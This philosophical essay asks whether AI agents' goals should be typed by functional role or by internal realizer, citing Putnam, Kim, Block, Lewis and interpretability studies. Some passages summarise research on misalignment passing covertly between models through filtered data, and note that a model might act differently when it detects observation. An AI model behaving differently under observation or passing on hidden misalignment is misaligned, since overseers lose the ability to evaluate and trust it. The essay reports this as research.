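The two networks might track a target in different ways. However, a code can look complicated just because nobody has found the right way to read it. Researchers first used nonlinear probes to read the board state from a model trained on the board game Othello, and Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a linear code for the same information. Where and how researchers edit a network also gives only hints about its mechanism. To meet Polger and Shapiro's relevance condition, researchers would have to show how each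 network gets from the target's position to a move.

### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a preference can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they told one model (the teacher) that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything related to the preference and fine-tuned a second model (the student) on the numbers. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

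Their theory relies on a common starting point. In a simplified version, suppose the teacher and the student both begin with weights $\theta_0$, and learning to love owls changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be a table of how much each output on the number task changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then shift by about $J\Delta$. Training the student to match them, with one small step of size $\eta$ on the squared error, changes its weights by

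$$\delta=\eta J^TJ\Delta.$$

To see whether the student moves towards the teacher, we multiply the two changes together:

$$\delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the numbers represent. This works because the same $J$ applies to both networks. If the student starts with different weights, it has a different $J$, and the guarantee doesn't hold. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, transfer between models with different starting weights mostly failed.

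Misalignment can pass between models in the same way. Askin and colleagues trained an aligned student on harmless prompts with a misaligned teacher that had started from the same model. The student became misaligned even when it wrote all the replies itself and the teacher only scored how likely each word was. The training data affected how misaligned the student became, while the teacher determined which fields and tasks the misalignment affected most.

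The failures between different models seemed to show that each network stores a preference in its own way. Even if that is true, the networks might not differ in kind, because a message expressed in one network's weights would also be unreadable to a copy of that network with its neurons reordered.

Later work has also weakened the evidence for a private code. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, the training text and its order, the size of the model and its architecture, and found that subliminal learning did not require the teacher and student to share any of these. A common starting point may make transfer easier, but quite different models must be able to pick up some of the signal. That part of the signal could be a shared internal code for the preference, or just ordinary associations in the text that all language models learn.

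*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives some support to the idea of shared associations. Students often picked up traits related to the teacher's trait as well as the trait itself, and the traits formed clear clusters in the models analysed. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The same paper lists GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B among the models in which researchers had found subliminal learning. OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the GPT results.

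### Whether preferences converge

Researchers can also compare models' preferences without examining their internals. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility to each outcome for each model. The fitted utilities described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and larger models had utilities more similar to one another.

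If this holds up, capable models may increasingly share goals by the preference criterion. It would not show that their preferences have the same realizer. Such convergence would, however, provide the kind of case needed to test for multiple realization, in which two systems share preferences but researchers have not yet compared their internal mechanisms.

Critics doubt that such choices reveal stable preferences. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that language models' answers to questions about values changed considerably with how researchers presented them. Forcing a model to choose between two outcomes can also turn a slight leaning, or none, into an apparent preference. And models trained on much of the same text may agree about which outcomes people usually call better, without acting on those judgements. A stricter test would check whether the fitted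 utilities predict what an agent does when it must give something up to get the outcome it supposedly prefers.

### The same neurons with opposite effects

Just as different structures might serve the same goal, the same components can serve opposed goals. The clearest example comes from reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's replies so that developers can train it to produce higher-scoring ones. A reward model does not pursue outcomes itself, but its scores shape what the chatbot learns to pursue.

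For *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (June 2026), Tanwar and Atanasova trained three kinds of reward model. One was trained on human judgements of which reply was more helpful, another on judgements of which was less harmful, and the third on both. In one example, a user asks for an email address. The harmlessness model scores a refusal on privacy grounds higher, while the helpfulness model scores the reply that gives the information higher. Tanwar and Atanasova trained each kind three times from each of six small language models, producing 54 reward models.

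For each model, they listed the 10% of neurons that were most active on examples of its own objective. Of the neurons on either the helpfulness list or the harmlessness list, about 50% were on both. Random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%, so only about 20 percentage points of the overlap were beyond what chance would produce.

Switching off these shared neurons in the model trained on both objectives lowered its accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons on only one list changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

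To find out what the shared neurons did, Tanwar and Atanasova copied those neurons' activations into the mixed model, first from the helpfulness model and then from the harmlessness model. They scored each task +1 if both changes moved the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. The average score was −0.500 on harmlessness tasks, compared with 0.375 for random neurons, and −0.039 on helpfulness tasks, compared with 0.088. The two sets of activations therefore had opposite effects on accuracy in many of the harmlessness tasks, but there was little sign of this in the helpfulness tasks.

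The models in each comparison began as the same network, so each neuron in one has an obvious counterpart in the others. But these counterparts are only guaranteed to share a location, because training can change both what activates a neuron and what it affects. Polger and Shapiro made a similar point about cells in a monkey's brain that start responding to a different part of the hand. The helpfulness and harmlessness models may use the same neurons in different mechanisms. If so, those neurons are not a single kind of realizer filling two roles. A safety tool that only checked which neurons were active could still mistake one objective for the other.

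## The argument for typing goals by role

Putnam used multiple realizability to argue that pain is not a kind of brain state. A similar argument about goals goes like this:

1. When two systems share a goal, what we learn about one helps us predict what the other will do.
2. Some systems that share a goal have realizers of different kinds.
3. If systems with different kinds of realizer share a goal, that goal is not identical to any one of those kinds of realizer.
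4. Therefore at least some goals are kinds of role.

The third claim is a matter of logic, since one thing can't be identical to each of two different things. But the second and third claims show only that a shared goal is not a single kind of realizer, so "wanting the coin" might still be a loose phrase for several unrelated conditions. The conclusion also needs the claim about prediction, which is meant to rule this out. If findings carry over from one coin-seeker to another, the two must have something in common, and if their realizers differ, their shared role is the obvious candidate.

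### Predictions that carry over

The standard example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comes from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn (1984). A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone booth and dials 9 and then 1. The next digit will almost certainly be another 1, because the pedestrian wants help and knows that the emergency number is 911. Someone who studied only nerve signals and muscle contractions might explain this one call but would miss the general pattern, because there are countless physical ways to learn the number, notice an accident and press a key.

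The prediction depends on a belief as well as a goal. A pedestrian in Britain with the same goal would dial 9 and then another 9, because the number there is 999. Once we know the goal and the belief, we can predict the call for any caller and any sort of phone.

Still, the higher-level explanation isn't better for every purpose. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) discusses Putnam's example of a rigid round peg, one inch across, that won't go through a square hole with a one-inch diagonal. The hole's sides are about 0.71 inches long, so the peg won't fit whether it is made of steel, wood or glass. But only an account of the materials can explain why a particular peg crumbles or a board splits. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues more generally that science aims for both breadth and depth, and that no objective rule ranks one above the other. Likewise, a maze agent's goal may predict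 its route through a new maze, while its circuits may explain why a certain pattern on the wall confuses it.

### Kim's dilemma

Jaegwon Kim doubts that a multiply realized kind can support predictions. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), he compares pain to jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose geologists have examined millions of pieces of green jade and then discover that all of it was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. In Kim's terms, "jade is green" is not projectible, meaning the observed cases don't support predictions about new ones.

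Block gives a medical version. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of them also belongs to the group of people with arthritis or lupus. If their cases confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone in that wider group, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus, even though no lupus patient had taken it.

Now suppose that a goal $G$ has three possible realizers. The laws of nature then guarantee that a system has the goal exactly when it has one of them:

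$$G \leftrightarrow (R_1 \text{ or } R_2 \text{ or } R_3).$$

Fodor denied that a mixed list like the one on the right is a genuine kind. Kim asks why the state on the left should count as one, since it occurs in exactly the same systems. If the list is a genuine kind, we can identify the goal with it, and multiple realization no longer prevents reduction. If the list is not a genuine kind, neither is the goal. Kim prefers the second option. He argues that even if experiments on people showed that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety, we should not expect the same of Martians whose brains are wired differently.

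Fodor replied that the list for jade is closed, since only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, while the list for pain is open, since pain could have realizers that don't yet exist. Block thinks this strengthens Kim's case, because an open list is even less likely to support predictions.

Block himself replies that the realizers of a mental state are probably less varied than the examples of jade and pain suggest, because the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. He calls this the Disney Principle, after the films in which teacups can think. A real thinking thing needs far more structure than a teacup has. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design also make different things alike. Schoolchildren, for instance, learn fractions in many ways but end up with much the same understanding.

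Some findings should therefore carry over between different realizers and others should not. A pigeon trained to respond to one colour also responds to similar colours, but less often the more they differ. The psychologist Roger Shepard found that the response falls off roughly as

$$g(d)=e^{-kd},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two stimuli in an abstract psychological space and $k$ sets how fast the response falls. If some distance halves the response, twice that distance cuts it to a quarter. The same curve fits people's perception of Morse code. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build in such a curve, given simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, so Block would expect to find it in the next evolved creature we study. In contrast, some pilots in the unpressurised planes of the Second World War felt pain from old dental work that they had undergone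 without anaesthetic. That is probably an accident of how human nerves work, and we have little reason to expect it in a creature with different ones.

Block concludes that being a kind is "relative and graded". Pain can be a good kind for predicting what selection or design favours but a poor one for predicting quirks of the particular system that realizes it.

This suits trained networks well, because training is a form of selection. Two agents rewarded in training for reaching a coin will probably share the abilities that help them reach it, such as getting round obstacles, whatever their circuits are like. We have much less reason to expect the same misleading image to fool both. Block admits that it is easy to invent a story about why evolution would favour almost any trait, and hard to check it. Such claims are easier to check for networks, because researchers can train a hundred agents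 with different designs and see which behaviours recur.

Kim also argues that pains with different realizers would belong to different scientific kinds, because such kinds group things with similar causal powers and each instance of a mental state has exactly the causal powers of its realizer. Block responds by separating prediction from causation. People design pens for one purpose, so we can predict that a pen we have never seen will not dissolve in ink, but it does not follow that being a pen causes anything. The argument for typing goals by role requires only that roles support such predictions.

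### Brittle steel and brittle glass

Colin Klein raises a similar doubt with an example from materials science. Steel and glass can both be brittle, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Klein finds that few if any discoveries about brittle steel apply to brittle glass. In *An ideal solution to disputes about multiply realized kinds*, Klein proposes that many terms like "brittle" refer to idealised models. Such a model can be useful in explanations even if nothing in the world fits it exactly.

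Goals may well be like this. When we say that an agent wants the coin, we may be comparing it with an ideal coin-seeker that always takes the best route it knows of. If so, predictions based on the ideal apply to real agents only to the extent that they resemble it, but researchers can measure the resemblance. For example, simple preference scores predicted most of the choices of Brown and Young's maze agents without any knowledge of the agents' circuits.

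A harder problem is that some generalisations about goals are true by definition. "Coin-seekers tend to go to coins" just repeats what "coin-seeker" means, as "sleeping pills cause sleep" repeats what "sleeping pill" means. Block points out that if one sleeping pill also causes cancer, we have little reason to think that a chemically different one will. To show that goals are useful kinds, researchers need findings that go beyond the definition, as Shepard's curve does for perception. One candidate is the drift in agents' stated goals after long spells of work on an instrumental task. If stated goals drifted in the same way in agents with very different designs, that would be good evidence that goals are kinds in their own right.

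### How many realizers a goal can have

Everything that makes predictions carry over from one system to another also tends to make their realizers more alike, which threatens the claim that systems with a shared goal can have different kinds of realizer. Lawrence Shapiro put this as a dilemma in 2000. If two realizers share most of the relevant causal properties, they are not really different realizers. If they share few of them, then few laws will apply to both, and those will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice.

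Block thinks there is room between these options because selection acts on what a thing does and not directly on what it is made of. Every eye has to bring light to a sensitive surface without losing the information the light carries. This requirement limits which materials could serve as a lens, but it limits the layout of the eye more. Weiskopf (2020) defends the same position with cases from early vision, arguing that different species have mechanisms that are distinct even by the critics' own criteria but converge on the same functional properties.

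The philosopher Rosa Cao argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that function leaves much less room for different realizations than Putnam assumed. She starts from the premise that a thing's function limits what could perform it. Philosophers usually illustrate multiple realizability with things like mousetraps, which have one simple job, but a brain uses the same parts for many jobs at once. For example, ATP supplies cells with energy and also carries signals between them.

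A well-known thought experiment replaces a person's neurons one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. Cao points out that a neuron's activity also changes how it will respond in future, so a replacement would have to copy those changes too, and at the right speed. The more of these details the role includes, the fewer things can fill it. Cao even doubts that a green brain is possible, because although colour has no function in a brain, probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does.

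Cao's doubts concern all the states that together make up a mental life in ordinary conditions. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific abilities tested under restrictive conditions, and describes some neural network models as relatively successful alternative realizations of narrow human abilities. On this view, many kinds of circuit could realize a maze agent's goal of reaching the exit. A person's wish to be respected by friends is linked to mood, memory and tiredness, so if its role includes all those links, perhaps only something very like a human brain could have it. The goals of a general-purpose AI assistant probably fall in between.

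Some critics would look for a shared realizer at a middle level of description. Patricia Churchland replied to Pylyshyn that neuroscientists can develop their own functional theories, at a level between the physiology of single neurons and psychology. Brains that differ in detail might share a property at that level. For trained networks, that level could be circuits, and two agents with different weights might still have the same kind of circuit.

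McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, explain why this has limits. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that neuroscientists classify brain areas partly by function, which lets different species share an area. McGrath and Russin answer that an artificial network could share a brain area only if function were all that mattered. A "prefrontal cortex" would then be anything that handles planning and self-control, and it could be realized in as many ways as the mental state it was supposed to replace. Similarly, "the circuit that finds the exit and chooses the moves" describes every exit-seeking agent, but only because it describes a role.

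So far, no pair of trained networks clearly has the same goal and different kinds of realizer. The four chatbots that behaved badly under the control of different persona features are a possible case, but their dispositions may also have differed. Role typing does not depend entirely on finding such a pair. Cao doubts multiple realizability but is still a functionalist, holding that a state's role makes it the state it is, even if only one kind of thing can fill that role. But if every shared goal came with a shared realizer, role typing and realizer typing would sort actual systems the same way, and this argument would give no reason to prefer one over the other.

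### Which role counts

The least demanding option is to define a goal's role by inputs and outputs alone. In 1981 Block described a machine that shows the problem with this. Its programmers have listed every sensible typed conversation up to a certain length. Each time the other person types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, although it only searches a list.

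A maze agent of the same sort could use a table that gives a move for every possible sequence of views. Even with only 100 possible views, there are $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, possible sequences of ten. If the programmers copied the moves from an agent that plans its route to the exit, the two agents would always behave alike. But the planner has a state that makes the exit its target, and changing that one state would send it somewhere else in every maze. The table has no such state, so the programmers would have to rewrite its entries one by one to redirect the agent. If matching inputs and outputs were enough for two agents to share a goal, these two would share one, yet a goal explains only the planner's moves.

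Cao adds that the laws of nature would prevent anything built like the talking machine, which philosophers call "Blockhead", from having the right functional organization. Anyone who thinks the machine is a counterexample to functionalism has misdescribed it.

A richer role includes links to other internal states. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, compare several versions by asking whether language agents have desires. A language agent is a program that gives a language model a memory and lets it make and revise plans. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues put a group of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan.

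Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call one popular view narrow dispositionalism. It holds that an agent desires something if it tends to do whatever would achieve that thing if its beliefs were true. The view is narrow because it leaves out conscious experience, so an agent can want a party without feeling anything. The party planner clearly has desires on this view, and much simpler trained agents might too.

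David Lewis took the role from common sense instead. We collect platitudes such as "someone who wants a thing, and believes that an action will get it, tends to do that action". We then replace the mental words with variables and ask whether any states of the system make the result true:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\; T(x,y).$$

Here $T$ stands for all the platitudes together, and $x$ and $y$ replace wanting and believing. The Smallville agents store their goals and observations as English sentences, and their designers set up the language model to use these sentences much as common sense says people use desires and beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore think the agents meet Lewis's standard more or less directly.

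Psychofunctionalism, the most demanding version, takes the role from a scientific theory of human cognition. The party planner may well fail this test, because its internal workings are so different from a person's. Critics call the view chauvinistic because it rules out other minds just for being unlike ours.

| What the role includes | Does the party planner have a goal? | Does a lookup table with the same behaviour? |
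|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Yes | Yes |
| Dispositions to act, given beliefs | Yes | Only if dispositions to behave are enough |
| The platitudes of common sense | Yes, more or less directly | No, as it has no separate states for wanting and believing |
| A theory of human cognition | Possibly not | No |

A role taken from human cognition is useful for deciding whether a result from human psychology should apply to a machine. It is a poor way to compare two AI systems, because if both were unlike us, neither would count as having a goal, however similar they were to each other. To compare AI systems, we need a role that requires a goal to be separate from beliefs and to combine with them to produce plans, whether or not the system does this as humans do. Under this definition, the party planner still has a goal, but the lookup table doesn't.

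Identifying a goal requires its content as well as its role, because wanting a party and wanting a coin can work in the same way. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Yoshizawa and Kanai, 2026) includes both in its account of what makes an artificial agent the same self over time. In their view, a self consists of self-attribution, memories of its own past, a model of itself with beliefs, and goals and evaluations. Two systems have the same self to the extent that these contents and their causal roles are similar now, whatever their histories.

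Suppose engineers move an agent's memory files to a new language model. The agent still says that it likes chocolate, but it no longer chooses chocolate when offered several foods. Yoshizawa and Kanai would say that the content has survived without its role. If the agent still chooses chocolate, the preference has survived a change in much of what realizes it. That could be a case of multiple realization, provided the two models use the files in relevantly different ways.

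They propose testing goals by removing an agent's earlier commitment and then giving the agent choices in which keeping that commitment would mean giving something up. No current instruction would mention the commitment. If removing it changes the agent's choices, the commitment was guiding those choices and was not just a sentence in a file. They have not yet run these experiments and acknowledge that nobody knows how to measure the similarity of contents or how much weight to give each one.

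### Internal evidence for a role

Even if goals are kinds of role, it doesn't follow that researchers who want to know an AI system's goals can ignore its internal workings. McGrath and Russin show this by distinguishing two kinds of autonomy. Psychology has ontological autonomy if the kinds of state it studies are not identical to kinds of brain state. It has methodological autonomy if psychologists can and should study the mind without studying the brain. McGrath and Russin accept that, given some plausible assumptions, multiple realization supports the ontological claim, but deny that it supports the methodological one.

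Their example is chess. People can play it with a wooden set, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand, so no physical property makes something a pawn. Someone who already knows the rules can ignore what the pieces are made of. But for someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game, the matching size and shape of the pieces in the front row is a good clue that they all move in the same way. The clue might be missing with coconuts, but it is still useful in sets that have it.

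McGrath and Russin find that both sides of an old debate mistakenly assume that if a mental state has many realizers, studying one of them can't tell us much about the state. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks at best implement the symbolic processes that psychologists already study, so psychologists could learn little from the networks. Bechtel and Mundale reasoned in the opposite direction, arguing that mental states are not multiply realized because neuroscience has taught psychologists a great deal.

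Researchers who study AI goals are in the same position as the person watching chess, because training does not produce a list of the goals a system has learned. In the CoinRun experiments, an internal estimate of future reward suggested that one part of the system had learned to value the wall rather than the coin. That was evidence about a role, though another network could have filled the same role without such an estimate.

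In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue for putting behaviour first. They criticise a common method in which researchers list the typical features of a belief, desire or intention, find an internal state that has them, and conclude that the model has that mental state. Their main objection is that several mental states can fit the same list. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance and belief can lead to the same statements in court, and we tell them apart by changing the evidence or the stakes and seeing whether the attitude changes.

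Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. When Claude, Anthropic's language model, was writing a rhyming couplet, a rhyme it had not chosen still influenced the line. One philosopher took this as a sign that the model had no real commitment to the word it had chosen. But people often carry out one plan in a way that keeps another open, so the other rhyme might have been a fallback. Friedman and Duede think that examining one internal state in isolation can't settle whether the model was committed to its choice.

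Friedman and Duede recommend observing a model across many settings, with different training, prompts, tools and conversation histories. They borrow an example from neuroscience, where some researchers doubt that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. It is better to watch birds fly first and then ask what feathers contribute. They still see a use for internal methods but do not expect them to provide even the largest part of the explanation.

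This is good advice about where to start. Nobody would have looked for a state that favours the wall if the CoinRun agent had not run past the coin. The advice also fits role typing, since a role includes what a state would do in situations that have not yet come up. But observing more behaviour will not always settle the matter. The planner and the lookup table behave alike in every maze, so we could tell them apart only by examining their insides. Friedman and Duede themselves suggest that a model might behave differently when it detects that it is being observed. If it does so reliably, further tests of the same kind will give the same misleading result.

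## The argument for typing goals by realizer

If researchers can't always infer a system's goal from its behaviour, they have to look inside the system, and they may then identify the goal with the structure they find there. Typing goals by realizer also suits people who want to change a system's goal, because they have to alter whatever produces the behaviour.

### Identities that hold locally

David Lewis held that a role description picks out whatever fills the role, much as "the tallest person in the room" picks out a particular person. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, turns this into a short argument about mental states. For a maze agent's goal, it would go like this:

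1. The goal of reaching the cheese is the state that fills the cheese-seeking role.
2. In this network, a certain pattern of activations fills the cheese-seeking role.
3. Therefore, in this network, the goal of reaching the cheese is that pattern of activations.

We identify the role by working out what we mean by the goal, and we find out what fills it by experiment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, earlier identity theorists expected scientists to find that two states always occur together and then choose to treat them as one because the theory is simpler that way. In Lewis's version, the identity follows from the premises, so no such choice is needed.

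Putnam had objected that pain might be one state in a mammal and another in an octopus. Lewis replied in 1969 with an analogy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A lottery can have only one winning number and that number can be both 03 and 61, as long as 03 won this week and 61 won last week. Similarly, pain can be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, with only one for each kind of nervous system.

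These are still identities between types, because a pattern of activations can recur in every copy of a network and in every maze that contains cheese. Lewis also accepts that all creatures in pain share a property, that of being in whatever state fills the pain role for their kind. But this property is a mixed list of possibilities, and Lewis denies that it causes anything. For example, meat fried in Footscray has the property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora, but it cooks because it is fried, not because it has that property.

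This argument is a good reason to care about realizers for intervention, because a particular maze agent's own pattern of activations causes it to move. The argument matters less for prediction, since a kind can support predictions without causing anything, as Block pointed out in reply to Kim.

Other sciences also have local identities. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate in place, it is the average of their maximum kinetic energies. It is something else in a plasma, and even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature because of the radiation in it. Patricia Churchland, Clifford Hooker and Berent Enç pointed out that the reduction of heat to mechanics is nevertheless a textbook success. The philosopher Nick Zangwill thinks the example is irrelevant to the mind. The example does show that local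 identities are respectable, but not that minds or networks have any. Physicists still need the general notion of temperature, because heat flows from a hotter body to a colder one whatever they are made of.

Kim gives local identities a more exact form. Where $S$ is a type of structure, $M$ a mental state and $P$ a physical state,

$$S \rightarrow (M \leftrightarrow P).$$

In words, any system with structure $S$ is in state $M$ exactly when it is in state $P$. Kim requires the match in both directions because an engineer building a system with a certain psychology has to control both when a state occurs and when it doesn't.

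Few findings about networks meet this standard. Nadaf induced misalignment by adding certain directions, but removing those directions after fine-tuning left most of the misalignment in place. If the model has other ways to produce the same behaviour, $P$ has to include them too. Kim allows this, so $P$ can be a list of alternatives even within one system. Lewis holds that when two states fill a role, the role's name may be ambiguous between them.

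### Choosing the domain

For networks, the type of structure could be a single training run, a base model (the shared starting point of many fine-tuned versions) or a whole architecture.

| One identity for each | What it covers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Every copy of one trained network | Researchers must start again after each new training run |
| Base model | All fine-tuned versions of one network | Researchers must start again with each new base model, and the fine-tunes may still differ |
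| Architecture | All networks with one design, whatever their starting weights and data | The identity is much more likely to be false |

Kim considered the objection that people's brains differ so much that even a single species is too wide a domain. He replied that neuroscientists look for mechanisms common to the species because they have good reason to think these exist. If everyone's brain worked differently, each person's mental states would still depend lawfully on that person's brain, but finding out how might not be worth the effort. Ronald Endicott argues that if the types become narrow enough, we are no longer reducing one type to another, only matching up particular events.

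This is less of a problem for networks than for people, because a company can run thousands of exact copies of one network, and a detector for a goal in one copy would work in all of them. But the detector might stop working after further training, and it would reveal nothing about a competitor's model.

Choosing the base model as the domain gives more generality, and Soligo and colleagues' finding that several misaligned fine-tunes shared a direction is the kind of evidence that supports this choice. But in Olmo, the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular. The results for architectures are also mixed. Attention strength largely determined whether a network looked like a Clock or a Pizza, but networks that learned group operations often used different sets of matrices even when only their starting weights differed.

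We can't save an identity by redrawing its domain afterwards. "In every network where circuit $R$ fills the cheese-seeking role, the goal of reaching the cheese is circuit $R$" is true on Lewis's view whatever $R$ is, so it is uninformative. For the identity to be useful, engineers must be able to recognise its domain before they find the circuit, for example from a model's design or training history.

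The choice of domain can also change whether a system has a goal at all. *Lewisian Semantics for Restricted Type-Identities* gives a compact version of Lewis's idea that something is in pain if it is in a state that plays the pain role in normal members of its kind. On this view, a person can be in pain even if the pain has strange causes and effects, or if paralysis keeps it from affecting their behaviour.

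Suppose a certain pattern of activations makes most agents built on one base model head for the cheese, but makes one fine-tuned agent run away from it. Under the definition, the fine-tuned agent wants the cheese if its kind is everything built on that base model, but not if its kind is its own training run, whose copies all run away. The definition doesn't specify which kind to use, and anyone who expects the agent to approach the cheese because it "wants" it will be wrong. The definition does work for an agent that is prevented from moving, since its goal can still be found even though its behaviour gives no sign of it.

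### The argument from universality

Nobody would have to choose a domain if the same structure filled a goal's role in every network. The universality hypothesis suggests an argument that this is so:

1. Recurrence: separately trained networks learn the same features.
2. Inclusion: these shared features include the structures that fill goal roles.
3. Same feature, same realizer: if two networks have the same feature, they have the same kind of realizer.
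4. Therefore we can identify each goal with a kind of internal structure.

There is reasonable evidence for recurrence among language models, such as the rotation that let a German model use an English model's information about capital cities. The evidence is weaker for single features and for models with very different designs.

Inclusion has the least evidence behind it. Most of the features researchers have matched have little to do with goals. The strongest persona feature was different in each of Vetter and colleagues' four models, and the directions Syed translated between model families had effects similar to random ones. Both studies had weaknesses that could have hidden a shared structure, so inclusion may still be true. But the studies were about personas and stray code, and there is even less evidence about states that direct an agent's plans.

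A defender could appeal to the contravariance principle, that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions. This may explain why capable agents would share ways of finding a route or recognising a wall. It gives less reason to expect them to share whatever makes an agent seek the cheese rather than avoid it, because seeking and avoiding require nearly all the same skills, and the difference could be as small as the sign of a few connections.

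The argument also has a gap. If a goal is identical to a structure in the network, that structure must be absent whenever the goal is. A cheese feature alone therefore can't be the goal of reaching the cheese, since a network that avoids cheese needs the feature too. The best candidate would be a circuit made up of the cheese feature and the connections that turn it into movement towards the cheese. There is less evidence that circuits recur than that features do.

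### Bechtel and Mundale on grain

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale defend shared realizers differently. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997), they argue that multiple realization looks common only because philosophers classify mental states coarsely and brain states finely. They discuss Putnam's example of hunger in humans and octopuses. The two states are alike if hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food, but they differ if we also consider which foods the animal looks for and how. Philosophers use the coarse description of hunger but describe the brains in fine detail. Bechtel and Mundale think that psychological and neural kinds will tend to correspond if we describe both at the same level of detail.

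If we sort agents into far fewer kinds by goal than by circuit, at least one goal must come with many kinds of circuit. Suppose we sort 100 maze agents into two kinds by goal and 20 kinds by circuit, with at least one agent in every kind. At least one of the goals must then come with ten or more kinds of circuit. If we instead had 20 kinds of goal and two kinds of circuit, at least one kind of circuit would have to serve ten or more goals. Both results follow from the number of kinds alone, so we would know them without examining any network.

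But having as many kinds of circuit as goals doesn't mean that each goal corresponds to one kind of circuit. With two of each, all the cheese-seekers might have one kind of circuit and all the exit-seekers the other, or each group might be split evenly between the two kinds. So Bechtel and Mundale are right that a mismatch in grain can create an appearance of multiple realization, but removing the mismatch doesn't establish an identity without evidence about the systems themselves.

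Their evidence comes from the way neuroscientists map brains. In 1909 Korbinian Brodmann published a map of the human cortex that has 47 areas and is still in use. He compared 55 species and gave the same number to areas that seemed to correspond. Later researchers distinguished 32 visual areas in macaque monkeys, mostly by how the areas connect to one another, and expected the findings to apply to people. In brain-imaging studies, researchers fit many people's brains to a common map and then average their activity. The average would show little if each brain performed the same task in a different place.

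*What is "the grain problem"?* questions whether the idea of a common grain makes sense. We can list kinds of vision from coarse to fine: vision, colour vision, colour vision with three types of cone, and normal colour vision with three types of cone. It is much less clear how to make such a list for the biological realizers. Moving from brain regions to cells doesn't provide one, because a cell is a part of a region, not a more specific kind of region. Similarly, weights are smaller than circuits, but a description of weights can be very coarse ("made of weights") or very fine ("made of these exact weights").

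Bechtel and Mundale's partial answer is that the right grain depends on why we are making the comparison. Suppose we want to know whether a lie detector built for one model will work on another. We need to sort the models' internal states finely enough to predict whether the detector will fire, and to sort lies finely enough to separate those it catches from those it misses. This stops us from choosing each grain just to get the answer we want, though it doesn't give us a common scale.

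### Features as functional kinds

Bechtel and Mundale define brain areas partly by function, since connections and responses help determine where one area ends and the next begins. But if function alone decides what counts as a prefrontal cortex, an artificial network could have one too. Multiple realization would then only have moved from the ability to the brain area. McGrath and Russin call this a "pyrrhic" victory for the identity theory.

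The same objection applies to features, perhaps with more force. A brain area also has a location and characteristic cell types, which anatomists can examine without knowing what the area does. The neurons of two separately trained networks have no common positions, and a direction in one network has no meaning in the other until researchers fit a map between them. Researchers fit that map, and match single features, by what the activations respond to and sometimes by what they cause. If that is all we mean by "the same feature", two networks share a feature when something in each fills the same small role. The universality argument's third premise, that the same feature means the same realizer, would then be unsupported.

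A defender could rightly point out that a good rotation matches more than one feature's inputs and outputs. It shows that thousands of activations are arranged in the same way in both networks, which is a fact about internal structure. But different circuits could still produce the same arrangement. Olah and colleagues' artificial curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones, and matching responses alone would not show whether the weights computed those responses in the same way.

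A better reply is that a functional kind can also be a realizer. A spring helps some mousetraps work, although "spring" is a functional kind that steel or rubber can realize. Likewise, a feature could help realize a goal even if several kinds of circuit could produce that feature. Universality would then show that cheese-seekers share a mechanism at one level, though they might not share one at the level below. This is a smaller claim than the identity theory of the 1950s, which was about nerve fibres, but it would be enough for someone who wants to build one tool for many models.

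We still need to say when a description stops being about the realizer and only repeats the role. In an example from Lewis, two calculators have the same design, and when they carry a number they store it in one of two registers, depending on the position of a switch. Lewis recommends saying that the realizer in both machines is a state of the register that the switch selects, rather than that different registers realize carrying in the two machines.

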